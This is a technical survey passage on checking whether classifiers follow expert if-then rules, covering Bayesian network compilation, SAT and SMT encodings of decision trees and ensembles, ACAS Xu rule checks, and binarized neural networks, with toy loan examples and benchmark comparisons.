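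The compilation step has since become much faster. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, separate the features with sets of variables instead of a single variable. They also stop early when the features seen so far determine the class. They compared their program with the 2019 compiler on 554 problems from five networks of 54 to 223 variables, with a four-hour limit per problem. The new program solved 492 and the old one 166. The solving time for one problem with 22 features, from the andes network, fell from 11,708 seconds to 12, although another problem from the same network still took 1,936 seconds.

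Zhang and Darwiche's program also handles more than two classes, but it does not produce a diagram. For each class, it first builds a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that is true of exactly the inputs outside that class. The branches of an "and" gate never share a feature. Zhang and Darwiche use these circuits to explain individual decisions, but a rule check can use them too, because they describe the inputs that do not get class c. An engineer could find out whether a counterexample exists by setting the feature values that the premise rules out to false and evaluating the circuit once from the bottom up. For checks that need a SAT solver, *Propagation complete encodings of smooth DNNF theories* (Kučera and Savický, 2019) shows how to translate circuits of this kind into clauses.

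### From the diagram to clauses

For decision diagrams, Stepka and colleagues adapt a translation from Abío, Gange and colleagues (2016), in *On CNF Encodings of Decision Diagrams*. It has one literal for each node and one for each edge, and each is true when the path for the current input passes through that node or edge. The toy diagram needs 6 literals for the nodes that test features, 19 for the edges and 2 for the classes, in addition to the 10 for feature values. Write d1:0 for the edge that leaves node d1 when Debt is 0. The clauses for this node and edge are:

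- ¬d1 ∨ d1:0 ∨ d1:1 ∨ d1:2. A path that reaches d1 must leave it by some edge.
- ¬d1:0 ∨ d1, ¬d1:0 ∨ (D=0) and ¬d1:0 ∨ approve. A path that uses the edge must pass through its start, match its value and reach its end.
- ¬d1 ∨ ¬(D=0) ∨ d1:0. A path at d1 must take this edge if Debt is 0.
- ¬d1 ∨ h0:1 ∨ h0:2 ∨ h1:0. A path that reaches d1 must arrive by one of its three incoming edges.

The other nodes and edges have similar clauses, except that the root needs no incoming edge. Two more groups of clauses apply to a whole level. The first requires the path to include an edge for the value the feature takes, so Debt 0 gives ¬(D=0) ∨ d0:0 ∨ d1:0 ∨ d2:0. The second requires exactly one of d0, d1 and d2 to be true. The root literal must also be true because every path starts there.

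Abío and colleagues' version of the scheme is the better one to implement. The list of clauses in Stepka and colleagues' paper never defines the symbol μ, which in the original stands for the node an edge leads to. Their clause about feature values also mentions only one edge, where the original has an "or" over all the edges with that value. Taken literally, their clause would require both h0:0 and h1:0 to be true whenever PaymentHistory is 0, but the path can pass through only one of h0 and h1. Every input would then be impossible, and every rule would seem to hold. Stepka and colleagues found many violations, so this must be a misprint and not a fault in their program.

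To check Rule A, the engineer makes "reject" true and "approve" false and excludes the values that the premise forbids: Income 0 and 1, and PaymentHistory 0. The solver then propagates up the diagram:

1. No edge into "approve" can be on the path. All of d2's edges lead there, so d2 is false.
2. The edges h1:1 and h1:2 lead to d2, so they are false, and the premise excludes h1:0. Node h1 has no edges left, so it is false too.
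3. The root's edges for Income 2 and 3 lead to h1, and the premise excludes its edges for 0 and 1. The root has no edges left, but it must be true.

The solver returns UNSAT without guessing any variable's value. Under Rule B, the premise excludes only Income 0, and the solver can find the path from the root through h0 and d0 to "reject", which describes an applicant with Income 1 and PaymentHistory 0.

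Abío and colleagues prove that, for a single diagram, propagation alone always finds a contradiction if the excluded values leave no path to the required class. With all the clauses above, the encoding has a stronger property called propagation completeness, which means that when some literals are fixed, including those for nodes and edges, propagation finds every other literal whose value follows. This helps because a solver also guesses the values of node and edge literals, and with a weaker encoding, propagation can miss a contradiction after such a guess. For example, without the clauses that allow only one node per level, a solver could guess that a path passes through two nodes on the same level, and propagation might not find the conflict immediately.

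### The benchmark on five networks

Stepka and colleagues timed the whole procedure on five networks, most of them well known from the literature, using the MiniSat solver on a single processor. They ran ten if-then queries and ten monotonicity queries on each network, with randomly chosen settings, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Network | Variables | Diagram nodes | Clauses | Compilation (s) | Average query (s) |
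|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admission | 3 | 3 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| asia | 8 | 3 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| child | 20 | 41 | 1,236 | 4.5 | 0.018 |
| alarm | 37 | 142 | 4,316 | 220 | 6.6 |
| win95pts | 76 | 260 | 6,257 | 280 | 3.4 |

Compilation takes most of the time, but an engineer does it only once per classifier and threshold. Translating the diagram into clauses took at most 0.02 seconds.

The query times are harder to interpret because the paper gives only averages over the two types of query. A monotonicity query puts three copies of the classifier into one formula, while an if-then query needs only one. The monotonicity queries may well account for most of the 6.6 seconds on alarm, and the if-then queries could be much faster than that average.

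The networks are also smaller as classifiers than their variable counts suggest, because the compiler takes the variables at the ends of the arrows as features and treats most of the rest as hidden. Zhang and Darwiche count 16 such end variables in win95pts, which fits the 17 levels that Stepka and colleagues report for its diagram if the last level holds the classes. Sixteen yes-or-no features have only 65,536 combinations. A program that took under four milliseconds per combination could list all their classes before the 280-second compilation finished, then check any rule against the list. The benchmark shows that the method works on networks from the literature, but not that it beats listing the inputs at this size. The andes problems are better evidence that compilation is worthwhile, since they have about 4.2 million possible inputs each and Zhang and Darwiche compiled two of them in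 half a minute or less.

### Eleven rules for ten loan networks

The loan study uses Credit10k, a data set of 10,000 credit records with eleven features and a yes-or-no value for CreditWorthiness. Stepka and colleagues used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. They trained ten Bayesian networks with CreditWorthiness at the root. To make the networks differ, they learned each network's arrows from a random tenth of the training data, using one of two learning methods chosen at random. They then filled in the probability tables from the full training set, again choosing one of two methods at random.

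They wrote the eleven rules themselves, in the role of the bank's experts. Every rule requires a positive class. Rule 0, for example, has conditions on seven features:

- Reliability, Debit, RatioDebInc (the ratio of debt to income) and FutureIncome above 0
- Assets at most 1
- Profession equal to 0
- Age at most 1

The numbers are positions in each feature's list of values, so an Age of 1 means the second age group. The solver then checked each of the 110 network-rule pairs.

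| | BN4 | BN9 | BN7 | BN5 | BN1 | BN8 | BN6 | BN0 | BN2 | BN3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules followed | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 72.30 | 68.10 | 72.27 | 72.33 | 72.43 | 72.40 | 72.37 | 70.03 | 70.03 | 68.10 |

Five of the ten networks violated every rule, and the best, BN4, satisfied seven. These differences do not show up in test accuracy. BN8 satisfied no rules, yet it was more accurate than BN4 by a tenth of a percentage point, or three of the 3,000 test records, so a bank choosing between them by accuracy would have picked BN8.

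The first rule that BN4 broke was rule 4. It covers applicants in the two youngest age groups who have no debt, the lowest values of Assets, and Worth at most 1, and who also meet the conditions common to most of the rules. Stepka and colleagues show two counterexamples, both with Debit 0 and Profession 0, one with Age 0 and the other with Age 1. Each fixes only some of the features, and BN4 gives a negative class whatever values the others take. Since both age groups have a counterexample, restricting the rule to one of them would not remove the violations. The study does not settle whether BN4 or the rule is at fault, and an expert on lending would have to decide.

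The count of rules followed is a rough measure because the rules overlap. As printed, rules 4 and 10 have identical premises, so BN4 fails three distinct rules rather than four and follows seven of ten. Rules 1 and 9 are also redundant, because rule 0 already covers everyone who meets either premise and has Assets of at most 1, and rule 2 covers those with more. A network that follows rules 0 and 2 therefore scores four points for two requirements. Only eight of the eleven rules are needed, and checking the rules against each other would have shown this before any network was compiled.

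Stepka and colleagues observe that higher adherence was not associated with lower accuracy, and suggest that following the rules need not make a classifier less accurate. The correlation in their results is about 0.12, but with only ten networks the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.55 to 0.70. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial loss of accuracy, a substantial gain or no effect. BN4 is an example of a network that follows most of the rules and comes within 0.13 percentage points of the most accurate one. But nobody trained BN4 to follow the rules, and the ten networks differed by chance, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a network would be if an engineer forced it to comply.

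The 2019 compiler is designed for networks whose features have no outgoing arrows, but both learning methods in the loan study draw arrows from some features to others. An engineer can get around this by attaching to each feature that has outgoing arrows an exact copy that has none, and using the copies as inputs. Stepka and colleagues do not say how they handled this. If a compiler treated these features as hidden, the diagram would describe a classifier that ignores them, and a proof about the diagram might not apply to the network the bank uses.

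### Whether a single diagram needs a SAT solver

Once the diagram exists, an engineer can check an if-then rule without any clauses by deleting the edges that the premise forbids and searching from the root for a path to the wrong class. For Rule A, the engineer deletes the root's edges for Income 0 and 1 and the edges for PaymentHistory 0. The search can then reach only h1, d2 and "approve", so the rule holds. For Rule B, the engineer deletes only the edge for Income 0, and a path through h0 and d0 leads to "reject", so the rule fails. The search visits each edge at most once, so its time is linear in the size of the diagram and negligible for the 260 nodes of win95pts.

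The 2024 paper contributes the SAT formulation, but this kind of check is older. Rule A holds exactly when every rejected applicant has Income 0, Income 1 or PaymentHistory 0. Chan and Darwiche list this type of check, whether all inputs in one class satisfy an "or" of feature values, among those that take linear time on a diagram. They also test whether two classifiers are equivalent, for example before and after rounding the probabilities. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) later used diagrams to verify classifiers from medical diagnosis and educational assessment, again without a SAT solver.

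For one rule and one diagram, that formulation adds little because, with the premise written as exclusions, the solver's propagation eliminates dead ends much as the path search does. Shih's thesis describes a trade-off in which an engineer can either translate a classifier into clauses with little computation and leave the harder computation to a solver, or do a heavy compilation first and get fast answers afterwards. Stepka and colleagues do the heavy compilation and then also use a solver.

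They justify this mainly by the fact that the formula can be combined with other formulas. Their monotonicity query needs three copies of the classifier, and they want to verify Bayesian networks as parts of larger systems whose other components are already described in logic. Diagrams can handle some of this. Two diagrams that test the features in the same order can be combined into one whose size is at most the product of their sizes, but each further diagram can multiply the size again. If the orders differ, deciding whether both diagrams accept some common input is NP-complete, as Kučera and Savický point out. Searching each diagram for a path is then not enough, but a SAT solver can take the clauses of both and look for a common input.

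Suppose the bank grants a loan only if two networks both approve, and one of its rules requires rejection whenever Debt is 2. Each network might approve some applicants whose Debt is 2. The combined system still follows the rule if the networks never approve the same one of these applicants, but checking each network separately cannot establish that.

Abío and colleagues encoded diagrams as clauses within scheduling problems and compared this with a specialised procedure that works on the diagrams directly. The specialised procedure was faster on nurse-rostering problems that had a solution, but the clauses did better on those that had none, because the solver could learn new clauses about nodes and edges and reuse them. Proving that a rule holds means showing that a problem has no solution, so these results give some reason to prefer the SAT approach when a check involves much more than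 one diagram. No one has published such a comparison for rule checks on Bayesian networks.

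## Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree already tests features against thresholds, so an engineer can write it as clauses without the slow compilation that a Bayesian network needs. A single tree can be checked without clauses or a solver. A solver becomes useful when the classifier combines multiple trees, as the toy loan classifier does with its three votes.

### Checking a single tree

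An input starts at the root, and the test at each node determines which branch it takes until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Each test narrows the range of one feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, like the premise region of a rule. Each input lies in exactly one of these boxes.

To check a rule, an engineer intersects the premise region with the box of every leaf that gives a wrong class. If all these intersections are empty, the tree follows the rule. Otherwise, each non-empty intersection is a counterexample box, in which every input breaks the rule.

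The toy classifier's decisions also fit into one larger tree. It tests whether Income is at least 2 and whether PaymentHistory is at least 1, and it tests Debt only if those two answers differ. Three of its six leaves reject:

| Income | PaymentHistory | Debt | Overlap with Rule A | Overlap with Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | Any | None | Income 1, PaymentHistory 0, any Debt |
| 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | None | Income 1, PaymentHistory 1 or 2, Debt 1 or 2 |
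| 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 or 2 | None | The whole leaf |

Rule A therefore holds. Rule B has three counterexample boxes containing 3, 4 and 4 applicants, so the classifier rejects 11 of the 27 applicants who meet the rule's premise. The check needs at most one comparison per feature for each leaf, which takes seconds even for a tree with a million leaves. Walking down from the root and skipping branches that the premise rules out is even faster.

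### Why combining trees makes the check hard

A single deep tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so engineers usually combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the forest takes a vote or an average of their outputs. In a boosted ensemble, the training program adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the classifier adds up the trees' numerical outputs.

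In an ensemble, the class depends on the leaves reached in all the trees, so a counterexample requires one leaf from every tree. Some input in the premise region must reach all of these leaves, and together they must produce a wrong class. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a loan classifier whose three trees have 3, 4 and 2 leaves, which makes 24 combinations. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* gives 2^(d·B) as the upper limit on the number of combinations for B trees of depth d.

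Many of these combinations match no input. In one of their examples, the first tree tests whether x is at most 0 and the second tests whether x is at most 5. No number is both at most 0 and above 5, so only three of the four combinations are possible.

When there are few features, such conflicts rule out nearly all combinations of leaves. The boosted ensemble that Kumar checked has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, which would give on the order of 10^137 combinations of one leaf per tree if none conflicted. But the trees contain only 2,280 tests, all on the same four features. Even if every threshold is different, the tests divide the input space into at most about 10^11 cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so there can be no more possible combinations than cells. With hundreds of features, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

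*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total, so in the worst case the problem is as hard as SAT itself. The proof turns a SAT problem with n clauses of three literals each into n trees. Each tree tests the three variables of its clause and outputs 1 if the clause is true and −n if it is false. The total is n if every clause is true and at most (n − 1) − n = −1 otherwise, so it is positive exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment. The trees in this proof have only three levels, so keeping trees shallow does not remove the difficulty if their number can grow.

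A construction in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* can be adapted to show that checking a rule is no easier for voting forests. For a formula with n clauses, the forest has one tree per clause, which votes "reject" if the clause is true and "approve" if it is false, and n − 1 more trees that always vote "approve". The forest rejects an input only if all n clause trees vote to reject it, which happens only when the input satisfies the whole formula. Checking the rule "always approve", which has no conditions, therefore means showing that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

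### A voting forest as clauses

Gisolfi encodes a voting forest in five groups of clauses and gives the result to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. The first group describes the paths through each tree. Every node has a literal that is true when the input passes through it, and the root's literal is always true. Suppose that node n applies a test T and sends the input to l if T is true and to r if T is false. The clauses are:

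- ¬l ∨ n, ¬l ∨ T and ¬n ∨ ¬T ∨ l
- ¬r ∨ n, ¬r ∨ ¬T and ¬n ∨ T ∨ r

Once all the tests have values, these clauses make exactly one leaf active in each tree. The second group of clauses makes a tree vote for a class if and only if one of the tree's leaves for that class is active.

The third group orders the thresholds across the whole forest, using a standard order encoding. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's example, let T0 stand for "x is at most 0" and T5 for "x is at most 5". Each tree on its own allows T0 to be true and T5 false, so only the clause ¬T0 ∨ T5 excludes this impossible pair of leaves. One such clause for each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough, so an engineer never has to list the impossible combinations. When two trees use the same threshold, Gisolfi adds clauses that make their literals equal. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues,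 2026) uses one literal for both, which has the same effect.

The fourth group counts the votes with a sequential counter, which keeps a running total tree by tree. Let v1, v2 and v3 be true when the first, second and third toy trees, respectively, vote to approve, and let s(j,m) be true when at least j of the first m trees do. The last column of the table shows an applicant with Income 3, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 0, for whom v1 and v3 are true and v2 is false.

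| Literal | True exactly when | Example applicant |
|---|---|---|
| s(1,1) | v1 | True |
| s(1,2) | v2 ∨ s(1,1) | True |
| s(2,2) | v2 ∧ s(1,1) | False |
| s(1,3) | v3 ∨ s(1,2) | True |
| s(2,3) | (v3 ∧ s(1,2)) ∨ s(2,2) | True |
| s(3,3) | v3 ∧ s(2,2) | False |

The row for s(2,3) shows the general pattern. Three trees contain at least two approvals if the third tree approves and there was already one approval, or if there were already two. As clauses, this row becomes:

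- ¬v3 ∨ ¬s(1,2) ∨ s(2,3)
- ¬s(2,2) ∨ s(2,3)
- ¬s(2,3) ∨ v3 ∨ s(2,2)
- ¬s(2,3) ∨ s(1,2) ∨ s(2,2)

The toy classifier approves when s(2,3) is true, so the query for Rule A sets s(2,3) to false. The rule's premise makes the first two trees vote to approve, which forces s(1,1), s(2,2) and then s(2,3) to be true. This contradicts the query, so the solver returns UNSAT without guessing any values.

Gisolfi's general formula can refer to literals that describe impossible vote counts, and the program has to fix these to false. For example, the formula for s(2,2) refers to s(2,1), which would mean two approvals from one tree. If the program leaves s(2,1) free, the solver can make it true and "approve" an applicant who has no votes, which would produce false counterexamples to any rule that requires rejection.

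The fifth group compares the totals when there are more than two classes. Gisolfi's version leaves ties unbroken, but *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, by Izza and Marques-Silva, builds the tie-break into the count. In a forest of M trees, the count is the number of votes for class k plus the number of trees that do not vote for class c. It is at least M exactly when k has at least as many votes as c, and at least M + 1 exactly when k has more. The engineer sets the threshold to M if the deployed classifier settles a tie in favour of k, and to M + 1 if it favours c.

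The counter keeps the formula small. For 101 trees, it needs 5,151 literals per class. Writing a clause for every set of 51 trees to say that they do not all approve, as the toy classifier's three "reject" clauses do for pairs, would take about 2 × 10^29 clauses. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) notes that any CNF for a majority vote grows exponentially unless it has extra variables. That paper uses a sorting network instead of a counter. The network swaps pairs of votes until all the approvals come first, and the 51st output then shows whether there is a majority.

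### Votes, averages and the claim to be first

A formula that counts votes does not correctly encode every random forest. Forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, average the probabilities that their trees estimate. If three trees put the probability of "approve" at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, a majority vote gives "approve", but the average is 0.43, so the scikit-learn forest gives "reject". Izza and Marques-Silva changed the library's code so that their forests used majority voting. An engineer who encodes an unmodified scikit-learn forest as a majority vote could prove a rule that the deployed classifier breaks.

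In *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) described each tree as an "or" of its paths, joined the trees with a majority gate, and suggested giving the result to a solver. In May 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva published an encoding that counts the votes with a compact circuit called a cardinality network. Both papers were about explaining individual decisions. Gisolfi wrote in his thesis, dated January 2022, that his was to the best of his knowledge the first encoding of a voting tree ensemble in propositional logic, but these two came earlier. His work differs from theirs more in purpose than in encoding, since he used it to check requirements written by experts.

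He also argues for encoding nodes rather than whole paths, because a path encoding would require listing the feasible leaf combinations in advance. The 2021 encoding has one clause per path but does not need this list, because it places each feature in a single interval between thresholds, which already excludes contradictory combinations of leaves.

The 2021 experiments show roughly how fast solvers handle such formulas. Izza and Marques-Silva trained forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, on 32 data sets and computed explanations on a laptop. The average time per explanation was under a second for all but three data sets. Each explanation takes several queries that, like a rule check, fix some features and test whether another class is possible. But many of these queries fix most of the features, so checking a rule with only one or two conditions may take longer.

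### Boosted trees and SMT solvers

A counter works for votes because they all have equal weight. In a boosted ensemble, each leaf has its own real-valued weight, and with two classes the sign of the total decides the class. Engineers usually give these ensembles to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false logic. Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an SMT encoding for voting forests and reported that pure SAT was much faster.

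A leaf translates to its weight, and an internal node translates to "if the test is true, then the left branch, else the right branch". Applying this from the root down turns each tree into one nested if-then-else term, and the ensemble becomes the sum of these terms.

Kumar illustrates the method with a simplified earthquake classifier that predicts sideways ground movement when its total is positive. The features are the depth of the groundwater in metres (g), the strength of the shaking (p) and the distance in kilometres to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank (ℓ). There are two trees:

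- h1 = if g < 2.5, then (if p < 0.42, then 0.3, else 0.5), else (if p < 0.42, then −0.1, else 0.05)
- h2 = if ℓ < 1.0, then 0.2, else −0.3

The rule forbids a prediction of movement where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The solver therefore looks for values with g > 5 and h1 + h2 > 0. Its arithmetic rules out g < 2.5 without any ordering clauses, which leaves two leaves in each tree:

| | ℓ < 1.0 | ℓ ≥ 1.0 |
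|---|---|---|
| p < 0.42 | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 |
| p ≥ 0.42 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 |

Kumar's counterexample has g = 5.5, ℓ = 0.5 and p = 0.45, for a total of 0.25. The table also shows that the strength of the shaking does not affect whether the rule holds. The classifier breaks the rule at every site that has deep groundwater and is less than a kilometre from a free face, and follows it everywhere else, so adding "and ℓ is at least 1.0" to the premise would make the rule true.

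Boosted ensembles often add a constant, the base score, to the total. XGBoost, the library that Kumar used, stores it separately from the trees, so a translation program can easily miss it. If the two-tree classifier had a base score of −0.3, all four totals would be negative and the rule would hold. Kumar also rounds thresholds and inputs to the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost uses. Otherwise, the solver would calculate with exact values and might send an input down a different branch than XGBoost would.

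SAT-based tools can handle boosted trees if the engineer accepts rounded weights. Naik and colleagues translated ensembles into CNF and kept three decimal places. Rounding shifts each weight by up to 0.0005, so the total for 100 trees may be off by up to 0.05. To prove a rule safely, the engineer should treat totals within 0.05 of the boundary as possible violations. This could produce false alarms, but running each counterexample through the original classifier would expose them.

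### Bounds and purpose-built verifiers

An engineer can sometimes avoid the combinations by checking the trees one at a time. *Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019) uses an SMT solver to test whether each tree follows the rule. If every tree does, so does the ensemble. This method scales to very large ensembles because the work grows in proportion to the number of trees and the checks can run in parallel.

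However, the test can fail even when the rule holds. The toy classifier follows Rule A, but its debt tree, taken by itself, breaks the rule because it votes to reject anyone with debt. In a two-class majority vote, the classifier follows the rule if more than half of its trees do, and here the income and payment trees do. This weaker test can still fail when the rule holds, because different trees may make up the majority in different parts of the premise region.

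Boosted trees allow a similar test. The engineer takes the largest weight in each tree among the leaves that overlap the premise region and adds these weights. If the sum is not positive, no input in the region can have a positive total. In Kumar's example with the extra condition on ℓ, the sum is 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25, which proves the narrowed rule. A positive sum usually doesn't show whether the rule holds, because there may be no input that reaches all the leaves with the largest weights. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) then picks a tree, splits the region along its leaves, and computes new bounds for each part. The method repeats this until the bounds settle every part or no trees remain.

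The verifier in that paper is VoTE, which grew out of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's earlier tool VoRF. VoRF goes through the trees one by one, tracks the box of inputs that fits the leaves chosen so far, and drops a combination of leaves as soon as its box is empty. On a vehicle-collision task with six features, it checked forests of up to 25 trees of depth 20. The largest forest took about an hour and a half for small boxes around 3,000 test inputs. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) introduced VoTE, which extends the method from random forests to tree ensembles in general.

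*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that instead treats verification as an optimisation problem. For a rule like Kumar's, it would look for the highest total in the premise region. If the search runs out of time, Veritas can still return upper and lower bounds on this maximum. An upper bound below zero proves the rule, and an input with a positive total refutes it, so the exact maximum is often unnecessary. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas found exact answers more often than earlier tools and was orders of magnitude faster.

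### Aircraft collision-avoidance rules

Gisolfi compared his method with a neural network verifier on rules for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses a table of about two gigabytes to choose between "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Researchers had compressed the table into 45 neural networks and checked ten rules with Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier from 2017. The original table is not public, so Gisolfi generated a similar one. He fitted neural networks and a decision tree to it and checked the eight rules that concern the advice rather than the networks' numerical scores.

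| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Time (s) | Tree | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Intruder ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Follow | 7,214 | Follows | 8.61 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Not "clear of conflict" | Break | 21,145 | Follows | 81.38 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Break | 2,809 | Breaks | 9.02 |
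| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Undecided | Over 43,200 | Breaks | 6.63 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided | Over 43,200 | Follows | 283.41 |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Break | 285 | Breaks | 3.85 |
| 9. Intruder near, last advice weak right | Strong left | Break | 66 | Breaks | 12.41 |
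| 10. Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Break | 18,442 | Breaks | 7.31 |

Checking the tree took between 3.9 and 283 seconds per rule. Checking the networks with Reluplex took at least 66 seconds per rule, and Gisolfi stopped one run after more than 12 hours. On the rules where Reluplex finished, checking the tree was between 5 times (rule 9) and about 2,500 times (rule 10) faster. On rule 6, where Reluplex did not finish, checking the tree was more than 6,500 times faster.

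These times come from different kinds of classifier as well as different tools. The tree and the networks are different functions, as rule 4 shows, and the tree matched all of its training data while the networks matched 99.67%. Reluplex is also too old to represent current network verifiers. Still, where a tree performs as well as a network, choosing the tree can make the rules much easier to check.

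The comparison provides little evidence about SAT solving for ensembles, though, because it uses only one tree. There are no votes to count or leaves to combine, and a single pass over the leaves would answer all eight questions without a solver. The tree breaks five of the eight rules despite its perfect fit, so either the substitute table itself breaks them or the violations occur at inputs that are not in the training data.

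Gisolfi tested ensembles on the same task, with trees of depth up to 16. For most rules, the solving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of trees, far better than the worst case. Rule 7 did not follow this trend, even when he repeated the experiment. He suggests that the solver may have had more possible counterexamples to rule out or may have learned unhelpful clauses.

### Ensemble sizes in 2025 and 2026

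Solvers can now routinely answer a single query about an ensemble of around 100 shallow trees, and Kumar's checks at this size took a few seconds each. The largest figure in his survey of earlier work is 800 trees, which he attributes to Varshney and colleagues. They combined an SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, to check whether changing a few sensitive features could change the output. This check compares two inputs, so the formula has to describe the ensemble's behaviour on both, while checking an if-then rule involves only one.

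*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) measured how long it takes to verify that small changes to test inputs leave the class unchanged. The times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set, and grew exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, but the ensembles also differed in depth and number of trees, which may explain part of the gap.

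Counting violations is harder than finding one. Naik and colleagues tried to count the input regions in which a change to one sensitive feature shifts the output by more than a set amount. They used 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and limited each to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. Their tool solved 1,552, and the best general-purpose counter that worked from a CNF formula solved 721.

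Whether a rule check finishes depends on the width of the rule's premise as well as the number of trees. A narrow premise rules out most branches of most trees before the search begins. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features, VoRF checked 25 trees of depth 20 in about five hours when only a small patch of each test image could change. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let every pixel take any value, the tool had not finished listing the leaf combinations of five trees of depth 10 after 72 hours. A SAT or SMT solver does not have to list the combinations, but it also has more to search when a rule has few conditions. An engineer who has timed a solver only on small neighbourhoods of test inputs should therefore expect broad expert rules to take longer.

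## Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The last layer gives a score for each class, and the network usually predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks have real-valued weights, and a SAT solver cannot add and multiply real numbers. But in a binarized network, the weights and the neurons' outputs are all +1 or −1, so an engineer can write the whole network exactly as clauses.

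### A binarized neuron as a count

In this example, a single neuron decides whether to approve a loan. Its five inputs are order literals for the toy applicants, each +1 if true and −1 if false, and its bias is −0.4. It approves if the total is at least 0. The table shows the calculation for an applicant with Income 3, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 1.

| Input | Weight | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
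| I≥1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| I≥2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| P≥1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D≥1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| D≥2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The products add up to 1 and the bias brings the total to 0.6, so the neuron approves. Each product is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 if it doesn't. When a of the five inputs agree, the products add up to a − (5 − a) = 2a − 5. The neuron therefore approves when 2a − 5.4 ≥ 0, which means a ≥ 2.7, and since a is a whole number, a ≥ 3. In other words, it approves exactly when at least three of these literals are true:

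I≥1, I≥2, P≥1, ¬(D≥1), ¬(D≥2)

This is a counting constraint. It can be turned into clauses with the sequential counter that Gisolfi uses for a forest's votes. The neuron follows Rule A because its premise makes the first three literals true. The neuron breaks Rule B because an applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2 makes only the first literal true.

Binarized networks contain some real numbers, such as the bias here. Many also shift and rescale each neuron's total by constants learned in training, a step called batch normalization. All these constants combine into one threshold for the count, which can be rounded to a whole number without changing the neuron's output. If the scaling constant is negative, the count must be at most the threshold, rather than at least the threshold.

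### The first exact encoding

In 2018, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues published what they believed to be the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network, in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. They encode each neuron as a sequential counter whose final literal equals the neuron's output, and the next layer's counters take these literals as inputs. Comparing the scores of two classes also reduces to counting, because inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out. Before the first layer, a threshold converts each grey pixel to +1 or −1, which lowered accuracy by less than one percent.

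They tested networks with one layer of 200 neurons, three of 100 and an output layer on images of handwritten digits. For each image, the solver had 300 seconds to decide whether changing every pixel by at most a few grey levels could change the class. These are the results for 200 digits on photographic backgrounds, using the SAT encoding directly:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved that the class cannot change | Counterexample found | Undecided |
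|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 96 |

When the region is slightly wider, few proofs succeed, both because more images have counterexamples and because ten times as many cases are undecided. An if-then rule that leaves most features free covers a far wider region than any of these.

A rule that leaves more pixels free needs a larger formula. Narodytska and colleagues report an average of 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for small changes to an image. Their formulas are presumably no larger because such changes leave most of the binarized pixels fixed. If all 784 pixels were free and the thresholds were near half the number of inputs, the counters for the first layer alone would need around 60 million variables.

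### Counting inside the solver

A solver that understands counts does not need these variables. In 2025, Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat to read each neuron as a single constraint. For every neuron, the solver tracks how many of the listed literals are true and how many have no value yet. For the loan neuron, which needs three true literals, it then applies four rules:

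- If three literals are true, the neuron approves.
- If the true and unassigned literals together number fewer than three, it rejects.
- If the neuron has to reject and two literals are true, all the others must be false.
- If the neuron has to approve and the true and unassigned literals together number exactly three, all the unassigned ones must be true.

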